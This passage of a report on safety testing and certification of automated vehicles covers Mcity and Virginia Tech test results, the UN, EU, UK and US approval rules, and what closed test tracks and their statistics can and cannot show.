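| Vehicle turning left across the car's path | 99 | 55.6% | Fail |
| Vehicle merging into a roundabout ahead | 74 | 45.9% | Fail |
| Turning right | 37 | 32.4% | Fail |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% | Fail |
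| Vehicle turning right in front of the car | 72 | 2.8% | Fail |
| Turning left without a protected signal | 91 | 2.6% | Fail |
| Vehicle cutting in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Following another vehicle | 40 | 0% | Pass |
| Vehicle drifting over from the next lane | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane | 84 | 0% | Pass |
| Traffic light | 40 | 0% | Pass |

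The pedestrian results are the most worrying. Autoware hit people crossing away from a crosswalk in 78 of 99 runs at only 11 mph. It hit them in 21 of the 27 low-risk runs, where gentle braking would have been enough. In 15 of the 21 runs without a collision, the car passed before the pedestrian reached its path. At a crosswalk, at the same speed, it hit nobody in 150 runs and always began braking within a second and a half. The contrast suggests that the software relied on crosswalks to predict when people would cross, a weakness that an examiner testing only at crosswalks would have missed.

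With oncoming vehicles the fault was simpler. The car needed to move sideways, and it never did so in any of 153 runs.

Pass or fail is a rather coarse measure of driving. Autoware failed unprotected left turns because it had 7 collisions in 273 runs. It passed the test for a vehicle drifting over from the next lane, even though its front end drew alongside the intruding vehicle in 31 of 108 runs. Liu and colleagues therefore also grade each run from "aggressive" to "ultra-conservative". Autoware looks overly cautious in many of the tests it passed. When following another vehicle at a steady speed, it stayed at least 5.5 seconds behind, while driving manuals recommend 3. These grades don't affect whether a system passes, but they would be useful to a city worried about robotaxis blocking traffic.

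In the Driving Intelligence Test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of the simulated site. Its corrected estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 per million miles. Crash records miss some minor human collisions, but far too few to explain the gap.

The laps also exposed faults that no one had written a scenario for. At one small roundabout, a vehicle edging in at a particular angle made Autoware change its planned path and then freeze. The researchers told the developers, who fixed it. Elsewhere, the car stopped in the middle of a left turn on a green light because it predicted that a vehicle facing a red light would keep going. Autoware's manual already listed this as a limitation, but the testers found it without looking inside the software. A fixed list of scenarios would probably have missed the freeze at the roundabout, which is good evidence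 for including open-ended traffic in a driving test.

These results are less informative about commercial systems. Liu and colleagues chose Autoware because it is available to researchers, and accept that it may not match a system like Waymo's. The software is also no longer new, since the 2025 version of the study had already given the same crash rate. A test that catches software this weak could serve as the minimum Liu wants, but nobody has yet shown that it can distinguish a good robotaxi from a mediocre one.

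### A Tesla and a Lincoln on the real track

The physical tests at Mcity were a small demonstration. The researchers tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5, which needs a supervising driver, on two competencies: responding to a vehicle that turns left across its path, and to a child-sized dummy crossing away from a crosswalk. Low robot platforms carried the dummies, so the Tesla could drive over them without damage. It passed all ten cases, five for each competency, at about 20 mph. The simulated test of the same two competencies used 132 cases, each run three times, so the ten passes are encouraging but fall well short of a full examination.

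The setup partly addresses one of the Waymo engineers' objections to track tests, that a cautious car slows down early, so the emergency never develops. Each robot platform adjusted its movements to the Tesla's actual position and speed, so the testers could still create the conditions they wanted. They only had to attach a satellite positioning receiver to the car.

For the Driving Intelligence Test, the researchers drove a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware around an otherwise empty track and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They again fed the other vehicles' positions straight into the software. The Lincoln had several kinds of virtual crash, including one in which it braked for a vehicle that ran a red light but still hit it. Liu and colleagues give examples from these laps but no crash rate.

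A neutral examiner would normally need the developer's cooperation to run the Driving Intelligence Test on a closed commercial system, because the test requires feeding simulated vehicles into the car's software or sensors. Mcity could test the Tesla's competencies without Tesla's help. Under a voluntary scheme, the companies with the most to hide could refuse to cooperate, but a federal requirement could compel them.

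Neither 2026 paper tested a commercial driverless system. Liu and McGuire write in The Hill that Mcity has put a range of commercial systems through the competency test and found deficiencies that developers then had to fix. This suggests the test is useful beyond Autoware, but Liu and McGuire name no systems and give no scores, so readers can't compare them.

Detroit has come closest to using the assessment as its designers intend. University of Michigan's *Automated shuttle planned for Detroit starts safety testing at Mcity* (2023) describes a May Mobility shuttle starting the two-part test before it was due to carry older and disabled residents under a $2.4 million city contract. City of Detroit (2024) announced further testing at the nonprofit American Center for Mobility, which said in July 2026 that its research with the city had produced findings about high-risk scenarios for shuttles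 (American Center for Mobility, 2026). As the customer, the city wanted evidence before putting its residents in the vehicle, and it also planned to keep a safety operator aboard. However, Mcity was not an entirely neutral examiner, because the University of Michigan has a financial interest in May Mobility.

### Virginia Tech's 118 cases

Researchers at Virginia Tech, another public university with its own test roads, have studied the narrower question of which cases to include in a test when there is time for only a few. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws on a national study that recorded ordinary Americans driving about 33 million miles. The researchers cut the recordings into 15-second segments and kept 55,920 segments of normal driving and 90 crashes. They represented each as 48 numbers describing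 the car's motion and the vehicles around it.

From these they selected 118 cases. One step of the method spreads the selection widely so that it includes strange and dangerous situations, and 77 of the 118 are among the most unusual 1% of the pool. A further step gives each case a weight, so that the weighted set resembles everyday driving again. The idea is close to importance sampling, in that the tester deliberately picks too many rare cases and then counts them for less. The estimated crash rate is

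k × Σ λⱼcⱼ / Σ λⱼdⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the car crashes in case j and 0 otherwise, dⱼ is the distance driven, λⱼ is the weight, and k corrects for how the researchers assembled the pool. Dividing by the human crash rate, about 2.7 per million miles, gives a score that they call scaling risk. A score of 2 means twice the risk of a human driver.

No automated system has taken this test in the published work. Qian and colleagues demonstrate the score with invented results. In one example, a system fails five cases that resemble common driving and scores nearly 14. In another, a system fails five rare cases, mostly on bumpy roads with few vehicles nearby, and scores 0.0001. Both systems pass the other 113 cases, so the difference comes from how the cases are weighted. But few people would believe that a car that crashed in five of 118 short drives was 10,000 times safer than a human, as the second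 score implies.

As a check, the researchers scored the human drivers in the recordings, who should score 1. The drivers scored 1.18, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 3.14. The check uses the same data that produced the cases, so it is fairly easy to pass. The interval is also too wide for a close decision, because a system that scored 1.18 might be safer than human drivers or twice as dangerous.

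Michigan's simulated traffic reacts to the test car and can produce situations nobody has recorded, so it is better for finding unknown faults. Virginia Tech's 118 cases come directly from real driving and are few enough to stage on a track. However, the pool leaves out crashes in which no other vehicle was moving nearby, so it may contain few of the pedestrian collisions that Autoware did so badly on. The researchers suggest turning the cases into a shared library for companies and regulators. That would let everyone take the same test, but it would also let developers practise on the exact cases.

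## The case for official approval without official test tracks

Developers can practise for a published set of cases more easily than for an official who may open any test record, ask for another run in different conditions and refuse permission if the result is poor. People who favour official approval think these powers matter more than who owns the track. An authority that has them can watch tests on the manufacturer's own course or rent a track for a week. Without them, even an authority with an excellent track could still have to wait for companies to book it.

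Many European authorities already work this way. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency has long sent engineers to watch tests at manufacturers' sites. A few authorities, including the Dutch one, have tracks, but an authority doesn't need to own a track to grant approval.

The argument is stronger for automated driving than for most car parts, because so much of the evidence is in the developer's files. Waymo, for example, reviewed 419 simulated collisions and found that its scenario library had missed a quarter of them. An authority would want to read a review like this, which track testing would not have produced, before a launch.

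### The UN method

Governments negotiate common vehicle rules at a UN forum in Geneva, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. Its method for automated driving combines an audit, simulation, track tests, tests on real roads and monitoring after sale. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page from a service that tracks vehicle rules, summarises the resulting requirements for manufacturers. *Automated driving safety validation* (2020), an early working paper by the French government directorates DGITM and DGEC, better explains the purpose of most of these parts.

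The audit covers the company's safety management system, which includes its procedures for finding hazards, approving software releases and handling problems after release. Officials or a technical service also examine the safety case. The French officials wanted auditors to look at how the company describes its operational design domain, how it tests, and how it collects new scenarios from cars in use. An auditor might ask, for example, whether the scenario library includes a pedestrian in a dark coat between parked vans, and where the range of walking speeds came from. The audit can cover thousands of situations that nobody has time to stage, but a company with good written procedures can still build a car that drives badly.

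The developer runs the simulations, and the authority's job is to decide whether to believe them. One way is to repeat some runs on a track and compare. Suppose that 5% of the runs a car passed in the simulator would end in a collision on a real track. If the authority picks n of those passes at random and stages them, the chance that it sees no collision is

0.95ⁿ

With 20 runs, the authority would have about a 36% chance of missing the problem. It would need 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. An examiner who knows where simulators tend to go wrong, perhaps with wet roads or dark clothing, could pick those cases and need far fewer runs.

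Until recently, authorities had no agreed way to judge a simulator. In November 2026 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a method, ISO/PAS 34506. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, it assesses how well the simulator performs, how its makers developed it and how they use it. Canada's transport department funded the underlying research and led the project jointly with the University of Warwick. Manufacturers can use the result to support an application under the UN rules, but they must still meet the requirements of those rules. ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) with less agreement than a full standard needs, so the contents may well change. Wayve, a self-driving developer that contributed to the specification, already wants it to cover newer kinds of simulation.

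The authority or a technical service runs the track tests or watches the manufacturer run them. DGITM and DGEC wanted to reserve the track for repeatable manoeuvres that would be dangerous on a public road, and for checking the simulator. They wanted to use public roads to test how the car handles ordinary traffic and other people, and whether it stays within its operational design domain. They also wanted to combine standard tests with tests based on the system's own scenarios, and thought random tests deserved attention. Both ideas would make it harder to prepare a car just to pass the tests.

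After sale, the manufacturer monitors its vehicles and reports what happens. These reports should reveal rare events that no scenario covered, and they give the authority grounds to restrict or withdraw an approval.

The French officials thought that what the car does should count for more than how well the company documents its work. The UN forum leaned the other way. Japan's representative said when presenting the drafts in March 2026 that they rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This makes the rules flexible enough for everything from small four-wheelers to buses and heavy lorries. It also leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever reads the file, and two competent readers could disagree about the same safety case. The forum seems aware of this. A guidance document before its November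 session was meant to get manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies to apply the rules in the same way (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The May draft offered explanations and examples but, according to GlobalAutoRegs, added no new obligations.

### The law in Geneva, Brussels and London

The forum adopted two texts in June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's approvals under a 1958 treaty. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has similar content but falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes countries with self-certification, such as the United States. A country that votes for a global technical regulation agrees to consider it through its own rulemaking and may still end up with a different rule.

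Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the text on 30 July. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of members object within six months, so the earliest adoption date is the end of January 2027. Press accounts that call it adopted refer to the vote in Geneva.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) gave the EU its own rules for fully automated vehicles. Under the accompanying small-series scheme, manufacturers can register at most 1,500 vehicles of a type each year. The Commission now intends to lift this limit, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to a space in a car park and later returns to its user. To prepare for larger numbers, the Commission added a set of tests in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026).

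The valet-parking tests show how an authority can control an examination without owning the site. The manufacturer picks the scenarios that apply to its system from a common list. The authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand further scenarios, and either it or its technical service assesses the system. In one test, testers place an object in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, including behind a curve and at the bottom of a ramp. The car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid colliding with anything in or crossing its path.

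The wording has a weak spot, though. The test uses the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, as specified by the manufacturer. Read literally, this would allow a car that cannot detect a crawling child to be tested with a larger dummy. An alert official would refuse to accept that, but the test itself would not prevent it.

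European governments are also cooperating on road trials. By late September 2026, 22 countries had signed a declaration supporting large cross-border testbeds, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ramps up autonomous vehicle trials with new multi-country partnership* (2026). The testbeds are for trying vehicles close to commercial use in real-world conditions.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 emphasises responsibility. A minister may authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The government must write safety principles that aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers, which is higher than the average driver's. A named company is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. Ministers can suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and a company that withholds safety information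 or gives false information can be prosecuted. None of this requires a government test track. The government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

### The American plan

The United States is moving towards a federal driving standard of a different kind. The U.S. Department of Transportation published its national strategy for automated vehicles, *America Leads* (2026), on 3 September. The strategy creates no binding obligations, as Fischer explains in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (2026), written for the law firm Holland & Knight. The department plans to set minimum performance standards for automated driving and leave licensing and traffic law to the states. It also wants other countries to recognise American self-certification, but governments that have just agreed on a method for checking manufacturers'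 evidence may be difficult to persuade.

The Office of Management and Budget lists the planned standard in the federal regulatory agenda as RIN 2127-AM99. According to the entry, NHTSA expects to identify behavioral competencies and assess them with tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". It will also look for measures that predict and track safety for each competency. The agenda classes the project as deregulatory on the grounds that one national approach would help developers, who now face rules that vary by state.

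This work is at a very early stage. The agenda scheduled an advance notice, which only asks for comments, for October 2026, but NHTSA does not appear to have published it by early December. NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison wants final requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), NHTSA had already asked for comments on how to define and assess the safety of these systems. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, replied that no mature automated vehicles were on the market, so it wasn't yet clear what to regulate. That answer was reasonable at the time, but it would be hard to defend now that Waymo has such a long driverless record.

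The emphasis on objective tests follows from self-certification. Morrison wants standards under which a manufacturer "can know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements." NHTSA needs the same clarity if it later has to prove a manufacturer wrong. An approval authority can work with a looser standard because an official will judge each application. The American rule will therefore probably resemble Mcity's competency test more than the UN method. It would be clearer than a safety case and easier to enforce, but companies would know what to prepare for.

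American practice already resembles approval in one area. NHTSA must grant an exemption before a company can sell robotaxis without a steering wheel or pedals, though the same software in a car with a steering wheel needs no such permission. The agency granted the first of these exemptions for commercial robotaxis in 2026. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) seeks comments on how the agency should handle these applications.

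### Who wanted what in 2021

Members of the Intelligent Transportation Society of America were already divided over certification in early 2021, when the society held more than ten hours of discussions among them. The society's *Cross-Industry Automated Vehicle Policy Discussion Report* gives the positions by group. The table is best read as a record of arguments, because the positions come from discussions rather than a poll and the committee's chair was an executive at the self-driving company Aurora.

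| Group | Certification it favoured |
|---|---|
| Carmakers | Self-certification, with no compulsory third-party certification |
| States | Mostly self-certification combined with third-party testing |
| Cities and counties | Responsibility shared by an outside tester, the federal government and the manufacturer |
| Researchers | Self-certification under federal administration, plus a third-party certifier that is not a state |
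| Insurers | Federal certification |
| Technology companies | Divided, depending on whether they worked on vehicles or infrastructure |

Some of the reasons had little to do with finding unsafe cars. Some states wanted to keep self-certification because it might shield them from liability for a company's software. Carmakers feared that third-party certification would lead to type approval, and complained about handing over data that would help testing firms commercially. Cities were the most suspicious of self-certification, which makes sense because the cars would be driving on their streets. No group asked for a government-owned track in its answers on certification.

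Carmakers elsewhere have been more relaxed about official approval. Their international association, OICA, welcomed the UN drafts in early 2026 as a basis for certification. Many of the companies it represents have sold cars under type approval in Europe for decades, so the American objection is probably less to approval itself than to adding it to a system that has never had it.

### Whether authorities can do the work

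An authority can have full legal powers and still lack the people and equipment to use them. The states in ITS America's discussions all agreed that they were not equipped to certify a company's driving software. They also said they would struggle with the raw data, since one vehicle can produce four terabytes a day.

Equipment is the easier part. Albrecht, Barickman and Schnelle describe the tools NHTSA has and still needs for closed-course testing at its research center in East Liberty, Ohio. The center is on Honda's land, so the federal regulator already works without its own track. NHTSA (2026) told Congress in March that it was also studying simulation and tests that mix real and virtual objects. It also has a project on recorders that log a car's trip independently. These could be particularly useful, because an authority that has only the developer's log cannot easily tell when the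 car failed to notice something. Consumer Reports (2026) also discussed the data needed for credible oversight as one of the main subjects of its comments to NHTSA on the draft global regulation.

Expertise is harder to hire. People who can find the weak assumption in a simulator could probably earn more by building one. Scott Schnelle, one of the three NHTSA authors, appears to be the same engineer who later led Waymo's critique of track tests. European authorities get around the shortage partly by relying on technical services, which can spread the cost of specialists over many applicants. University proving grounds also have expertise; Mcity's researchers, for example, found faults in Autoware. An authority could hire such people for a particular case without owning their track.

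### Test houses that depend on applicants

Relying on outside laboratories creates a conflict of interest. In Europe the manufacturer normally chooses and pays the technical service, and can also choose which country's authority to apply to. A laboratory known for asking difficult questions may lose customers. American carmakers raised a version of this problem in 2021, when they asked who would accredit the certifiers.

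The EU tightened its vehicle approval system after the diesel emissions scandal. Under a 2018 regulation, national authorities must check vehicles already on the market, and the Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. These checks work well for exhaust gas, which an inspector can measure on a car bought from any dealer, but they are less effective for a safety case that rests on a simulator only the developer can run.

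Another reply is that the authority, rather than the laboratory, makes the final decision. Under the valet-parking rules, the authority sets the criteria and can add scenarios, which limits how far a friendly laboratory can favor its client. But this helps only if officials use these powers, and an authority with too few experts may approve whatever the laboratory sends it.

A better remedy would be for the authority to choose the test house and pay it from a common fund. Esther Duflo and colleagues tried a similar arrangement with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figures were higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others check some of their readings, the reports became more accurate and the factories polluted less.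 Test houses that developers choose and pay have the same incentive as the factories' auditors, though the reform might have a smaller effect for cars because judging a safety case takes more interpretation than reading a pollution meter.

Public ownership of the track would not remove that incentive if the operator still depended on fees. TRC Inc. in Ohio relies on a handful of large customers, and if it also decided which cars passed, it would have the same reason to worry about losing a customer.

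## What a test track can measure

Equipment and statistics limit what anyone can learn on a test track, regardless of who owns the track or pays the examiner. *Advanced Test Tools for ADAS and ADS* (Albrecht, Barickman and Schnelle, 2021) describes the equipment at NHTSA's Vehicle Research and Test Center in Ohio, where engineers surround a test car with robot-driven cars, foam targets and dummies.

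### Robot drivers and foam cars

The car under test drives itself, while everything around it follows a script. When a collision is unlikely, the other vehicles are ordinary production cars, because these look most realistic to the test car's sensors. In each of these cars, one robot steers and another works the pedals, though a person can sit in the driver's seat and override both.

If a collision is likely, the engineers use a foam car instead. Its vinyl covers contain materials that reflect and absorb radar, so it resembles a compact car to radar, cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). It rides on a low robot platform, as Mcity's dummies did. It breaks apart in a fast collision, and three to five people need about seven to ten minutes to rebuild it. Older targets, such as balloon cars, suited only tests in which one vehicle approaches another from behind,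 according to slides from NHTSA. The foam car can be hit from any angle, so engineers can also use it to stage collisions at intersections.

Pedestrians at the center are always foam dummies, even in scenarios that look safe. Some have legs that swing at a preset walking or running pace, but their arms stay as posed. A belt pulls them along the ground in a straight line at up to 20 km/h (12 mph). This reproduces a person stepping out from between parked vans well enough, but not one who hesitates, looks at the car and waves it through. The dummies also need to look the same to radar every time. Rossman, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined this for NHTSA in *Pedestrian Test Mannequin Radar Cross-section Repeatability Evaluation*.

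The timing depends on satellite positioning. Each vehicle carries a receiver and motion sensors, and a base station on the site broadcasts corrections that make the vehicles' relative positions accurate to about a centimetre. A car travelling at 40 mph covers a centimetre in about half a millisecond.

Like Mcity's platforms in the Tesla test, the foam car adjusts its speed to the test car's so that both reach the middle of an intersection at the same time. Once the foam car reaches its stop line, it holds its speed. Otherwise it would slow down whenever the test car braked, and braking wouldn't help the test car.

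### Limits on speed and numbers

In 2021 the foam car could travel at up to 80 km/h (50 mph) and survive an impact at a closing speed of up to 110 km/h (68 mph). Two cars driving toward each other at 40 mph have a closing speed of 80 mph, more than the foam car could survive. The center never lets its oncoming-traffic test end in a collision. If the test car gets too close, a steering robot swerves it clear, so the engineers learn that the car reacted too late but not how bad the crash would have been.

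The equipment has since become faster, and AB Dynamics' page *ADAS platforms* lists a version that reaches 130 km/h (81 mph). The pedestrian dummies in the federal account can withstand impacts at up to 60 km/h (37 mph). A car that approached the pedestrian in the dark coat at 40 mph and never braked would exceed that limit, so an examiner would have to run the test a little slower or risk damaging the dummy.

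Small sites also lack room for high speeds. At a gentle 2 metres per second squared, a car needs about 245 metres to reach 70 mph. With a half-second delay and hard braking, it then needs about another 85 metres to stop. Mcity's 32 acres would make a square about 360 metres on each side, which leaves little room to test anything else at highway speed.

To find out how many actors they needed, Albrecht and colleagues used crash studies and lists of driving skills to draw up 20 manoeuvres that involve other road users. The busiest needed seven actors. The center can provide two foam cars, four robot-driven cars and one rig for a pedestrian or cyclist, which is plenty for a four-way stop but too few to simulate a crowd. The center also had no animal target that a car could safely hit, although one of the manoeuvres was avoiding an animal.

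Staging scenarios on a track is slow. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a study based on interviews and a survey of practitioners, quotes two interviewees who said setup often took two weeks to a month. The survey's respondents mostly staged ordinary driving. Lane changes were the most common scenario, staged by 76% of respondents, while only 28% had staged emergency braking and 21% a collision. These dangerous events are the best reason to have a closed site, so many developers may be using their track time poorly.

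### Clean records and the 3/n rule

The formula for spot-checking a simulator also works in reverse. Suppose a system fails a fraction p of independent trials. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with n clean trials, set the chance of such a record to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record would turn up less than 5% of the time.

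The bound is loose when there are few runs. After 20 clean runs of a scenario, the car could still fail up to about 14% of the time, and after three, up to about 63%. Mcity's competency test runs each case only three times, so it has to pool similar cases.

The same rule works for driving if each mile counts as a trial. To show that a system crashes less than 3 times per million miles, roughly the human rate in the Michigan records that Mcity used, it has to cover

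3 ÷ (3/1,000,000) = 1,000,000 miles

without a crash. One car that covered 160 miles a day on a track, every day of the year, would need about 17 years. A fleet of ten would need less than two, but the miles would still be a poor sample of real driving. On a four-mile oval like the one at Waymo's new site in Arizona, a million miles is 250,000 laps past the same scenery.

An examiner who required a million miles without a crash would usually reject a system as good as Waymo's in the IIHS study. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, such a system would have only about a 28% chance of passing. The examiner could instead allow one crash and require more driving, about 1.6 million miles, to support the same claim.

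The distances are far longer for deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an account of their work, gives the distance as 275 million miles without a death, and the 3/n rule gives the same figure. The lone car on the track would need about 4,700 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, because the fleets of the day would take tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive the necessary miles.

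Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026. The company added about 50 million in the next three months, so it probably passed RAND's figure of 275 million in July. This doesn't settle RAND's question, because the calculation requires that nobody die in those miles, and Waymo's summary doesn't report deaths separately from serious injuries. The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, but Waymo has kept updating its software. Kalra and Paddock were right that a developer could not gather this much evidence before launch.

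### Staging rare events

Scenario tests avoid the mileage problem by leaving out the miles in which nothing happens. In principle, a system's crash rate is

crash rate = Σ fᵢ × pᵢ

where fᵢ is how often situation i comes up per mile and pᵢ is the chance that the car crashes when it does. A track can measure pᵢ. The frequencies have to come from records of real driving.

Suppose that a pedestrian in dark clothes steps out from between parked vehicles once every 500,000 miles. A car that drove a million miles would meet about two of them. On a track, engineers could stage the event 60 times in a few days. If the car avoided the dummy every time, the 3/n rule would put its chance of a collision below 5%, so such events would cause less than one crash in 10 million miles. Showing the same thing by ordinary driving would take 30 million miles. The track result holds provided that the runs cover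 the range of people, clothing and light that the car will meet.

As with Mcity's importance sampling, though, the result depends on the accuracy of the assumed frequency. If people actually step out every 50,000 miles, the same 60 runs are consistent with up to one crash per million miles from this event alone, a third of the total human crash rate.

Staging a situation on a track also loses its advantage when the situation is common on the road. Suppose a car has to slow down for the vehicle ahead once a mile. Sixty track runs without a failure are still consistent with a 5% failure rate, or 50,000 collisions per million miles. Nobody who has watched the car drive would believe that figure, but the track test doesn't rule it out. A day on ordinary roads would provide more than twice as many trials.

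A larger difficulty is deciding which scenarios to include in the sum. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) lists the method's assumptions. One is that testers have evidence that their classes of scenario are complete, or an argument for leaving some out. If nobody thought of a situation, testers don't know how often it occurs or how likely it is to lead to a crash, and they can't find out by running the other scenarios more times.

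### Choosing cases that tell you something

A poorly chosen scenario can also mislead. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that approaches a green light and can drive through without changing speed. The car passes, but the examiner cannot tell whether it detected the light. Li and colleagues call this a false acceptance. A false rejection happens when a car fails a test that no car could pass, such as one where another vehicle cuts in too close for it to brake in time. They think many tests built around extreme events make this mistake. Mcity tries to avoid it by discarding infeasible cases.

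For most of the eight openly available autopilots tested, passing a hard case did not guarantee passing an easier one. This is a problem for track testing, where time is short and examiners prefer to concentrate on hard cases. That approach is sensible with human drivers, because someone who can stop for a child at 30 metres can normally stop at 40. An automated car may choose a different manoeuvre at 40 metres and get it wrong. Commercial systems may be more consistent, but an examiner would have to check.

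*Testing predictive automated driving systems* (2022) says that if developers know the track or the test conditions in advance, their software may overfit, performing well in those conditions and worse elsewhere. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because engineers keep fixing what goes wrong on the track they use.

Some of these worries matter less when the purpose is to find a system's limits rather than to estimate its crash rate. DriveOhio, a state programme, wanted to run prototype Level 3 cars on rural roads. *Closed Track Testing To Assess Prototype Level-3 Autonomous Vehicle Readiness* (Rampilla, Freistuhler and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team first tested one with soft targets at the Transportation Research Center. They used the results to define a safe operational design domain, which the operator then followed when switching the system on and off on public roads.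 A few failures are enough to set these limits, and the team does not need to know how often each hazard occurs.

A comparison of driver-assistance systems by AAA (2020), the American motoring association, illustrates what a track adds to road driving. AAA tested five cars with Level 2 systems on closed courses and public highways. Waymo's *Study tests the limits of driver assist systems* reports that on the track the cars mostly performed as expected but hit a simulated broken-down vehicle 66% of the time. The most common problem in AAA's research, however, was that the cars drifted too close to guardrails or other vehicles. A track allows tests with obstructions that would be irresponsible to leave on a public highway, while lane-keeping faults are easier to see over long stretches of ordinary road.

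AAA tested only three of the five cars on the track because the systems in the Cadillac and the Ford would not engage on the closed course. It could evaluate those two only on public roads. Albrecht and colleagues expected similar trouble with automated driving software that works only in mapped areas, because the track has to be on the map and within the system's operating domain.

### How well three tracks match real traffic

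A track's roads are hard to change once built, which limits the scenarios it can host. In *How to Evaluate Proving Grounds for Self-Driving?*, Chen, Arief and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how well tracks reproduce real traffic. They compared Mcity with Almono, Uber's private track in Pittsburgh, and K-City, the South Korean government's site.

The researchers took their traffic data from a project in Ann Arbor that had fitted about 3,500 vehicles with short-range radios and recorded their paths when two came within 100 metres of each other. They selected 976 of these encounters, each longer than ten seconds, and used a statistical model to divide them wherever the pattern of driving changed, for example when a car stopped following another and began to turn. This produced 4,126 short scenarios. They kept the 2,476 in which at least one vehicle travelled more than five metres.

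For each scenario, a program treated the two vehicles' paths as one rigid shape, then slid and rotated it across a map of the track to find the best fit. The score for each path was

1 − D/L

where D is the total mismatch between the path and the nearest roads, and L is the number of points along the path. The program measured the mismatch on a grid of two-metre squares and set any negative score to zero. A path that lay exactly on a road would score 1. The program averaged the two vehicles' scores, and the researchers then averaged over all the scenarios and divided by Mcity's result.

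| Track | Area | Scenario coverage | Coverage per acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mcity | 32 acres | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Almono | 42 acres | 0.9862 | 0.7514 |
| K-City | 88 acres | 0.9943 | 0.3616 |

Mcity did best on both measures, but the tracks covered the scenarios almost equally well, with less than 1.5% between the best and the worst. Coverage per acre therefore mostly reflects how small a track is. It might interest a university that has to buy land, but it doesn't measure safety.

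The differences between types of scenario are more useful. All three tracks scored about 0.85 for vehicles that crossed paths with little interaction, because almost any intersection is suitable for that. When the vehicles interacted strongly, Mcity's mixture of roundabouts, ramps and oddly angled intersections gave it an advantage over Almono's similar square blocks. Almono and K-City scored slightly better for vehicles in the same lane, because their longer roads could fit longer encounters. A developer could use this kind of comparison to choose between tracks, especially with recordings from the city where it planned to operate.

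Chen and colleagues call their measure a baseline, and it is a low one because it compares only the geometry of roads and paths. It leaves out lane counts, road width, hills, traffic rules and pedestrians, and does not check whether a vehicle has enough road to reach the recorded speed. The traffic was recorded in Mcity's home town, which may have raised Mcity's score slightly. A high score therefore shows that a track's roads have suitable shapes, but the examiner still has to create the dangerous situations.

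### Real people, dummies and virtual traffic

Examiners can introduce that danger in several ways. *Modes of Automated Driving System Scenario Testing* (Antkiewicz, Kahn and colleagues, 2020) compares four of them, based on a project between the University of Waterloo in Canada and AAA. The researchers used Waterloo's automated car, the "UW Moose", and six scenarios that involved pedestrians, other vehicles and debris on the road. The four modes were a closed course with real people and vehicles, a closed course with surrogates such as dummies, simulation, and mixed reality, in which a real car on a track reacts partly to virtual objects. The researchers compared the modes on eight criteria and made twelve recommendations for choosing between them. They left out open-road driving because they thought it needed a different method, according to *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case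 Results* (2021).

Real actors can move naturally, for instance by glancing at the car before they cross, but they have to keep a safe distance or the car has to go slowly. With dummies, the examiner can let the event continue to a collision.

Mixed reality is the most interesting of the four for a public track, because it could provide the crowds and heavy traffic that physical equipment cannot. Waabi's *mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of av safety* describes the version used by Waabi, a developer of self-driving trucks. As the truck drives around a closed track, software alters its sensor data in real time, adding vehicles or changing the lighting. The truck's normal driving software processes the altered data, and the real brakes and steering respond. An examiner could surround the truck with dozens of simulated vehicles and let it hit one without damaging anything.

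The simulator limits how realistic the virtual vehicles can be. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns that tests connecting a real vehicle to a simulated world miss imperfections such as sensor noise and changing light, and that adding virtual objects to real sensor data solves only part of the problem. Still, Waabi's approach includes perception, which Mcity's laps with the Lincoln left out.

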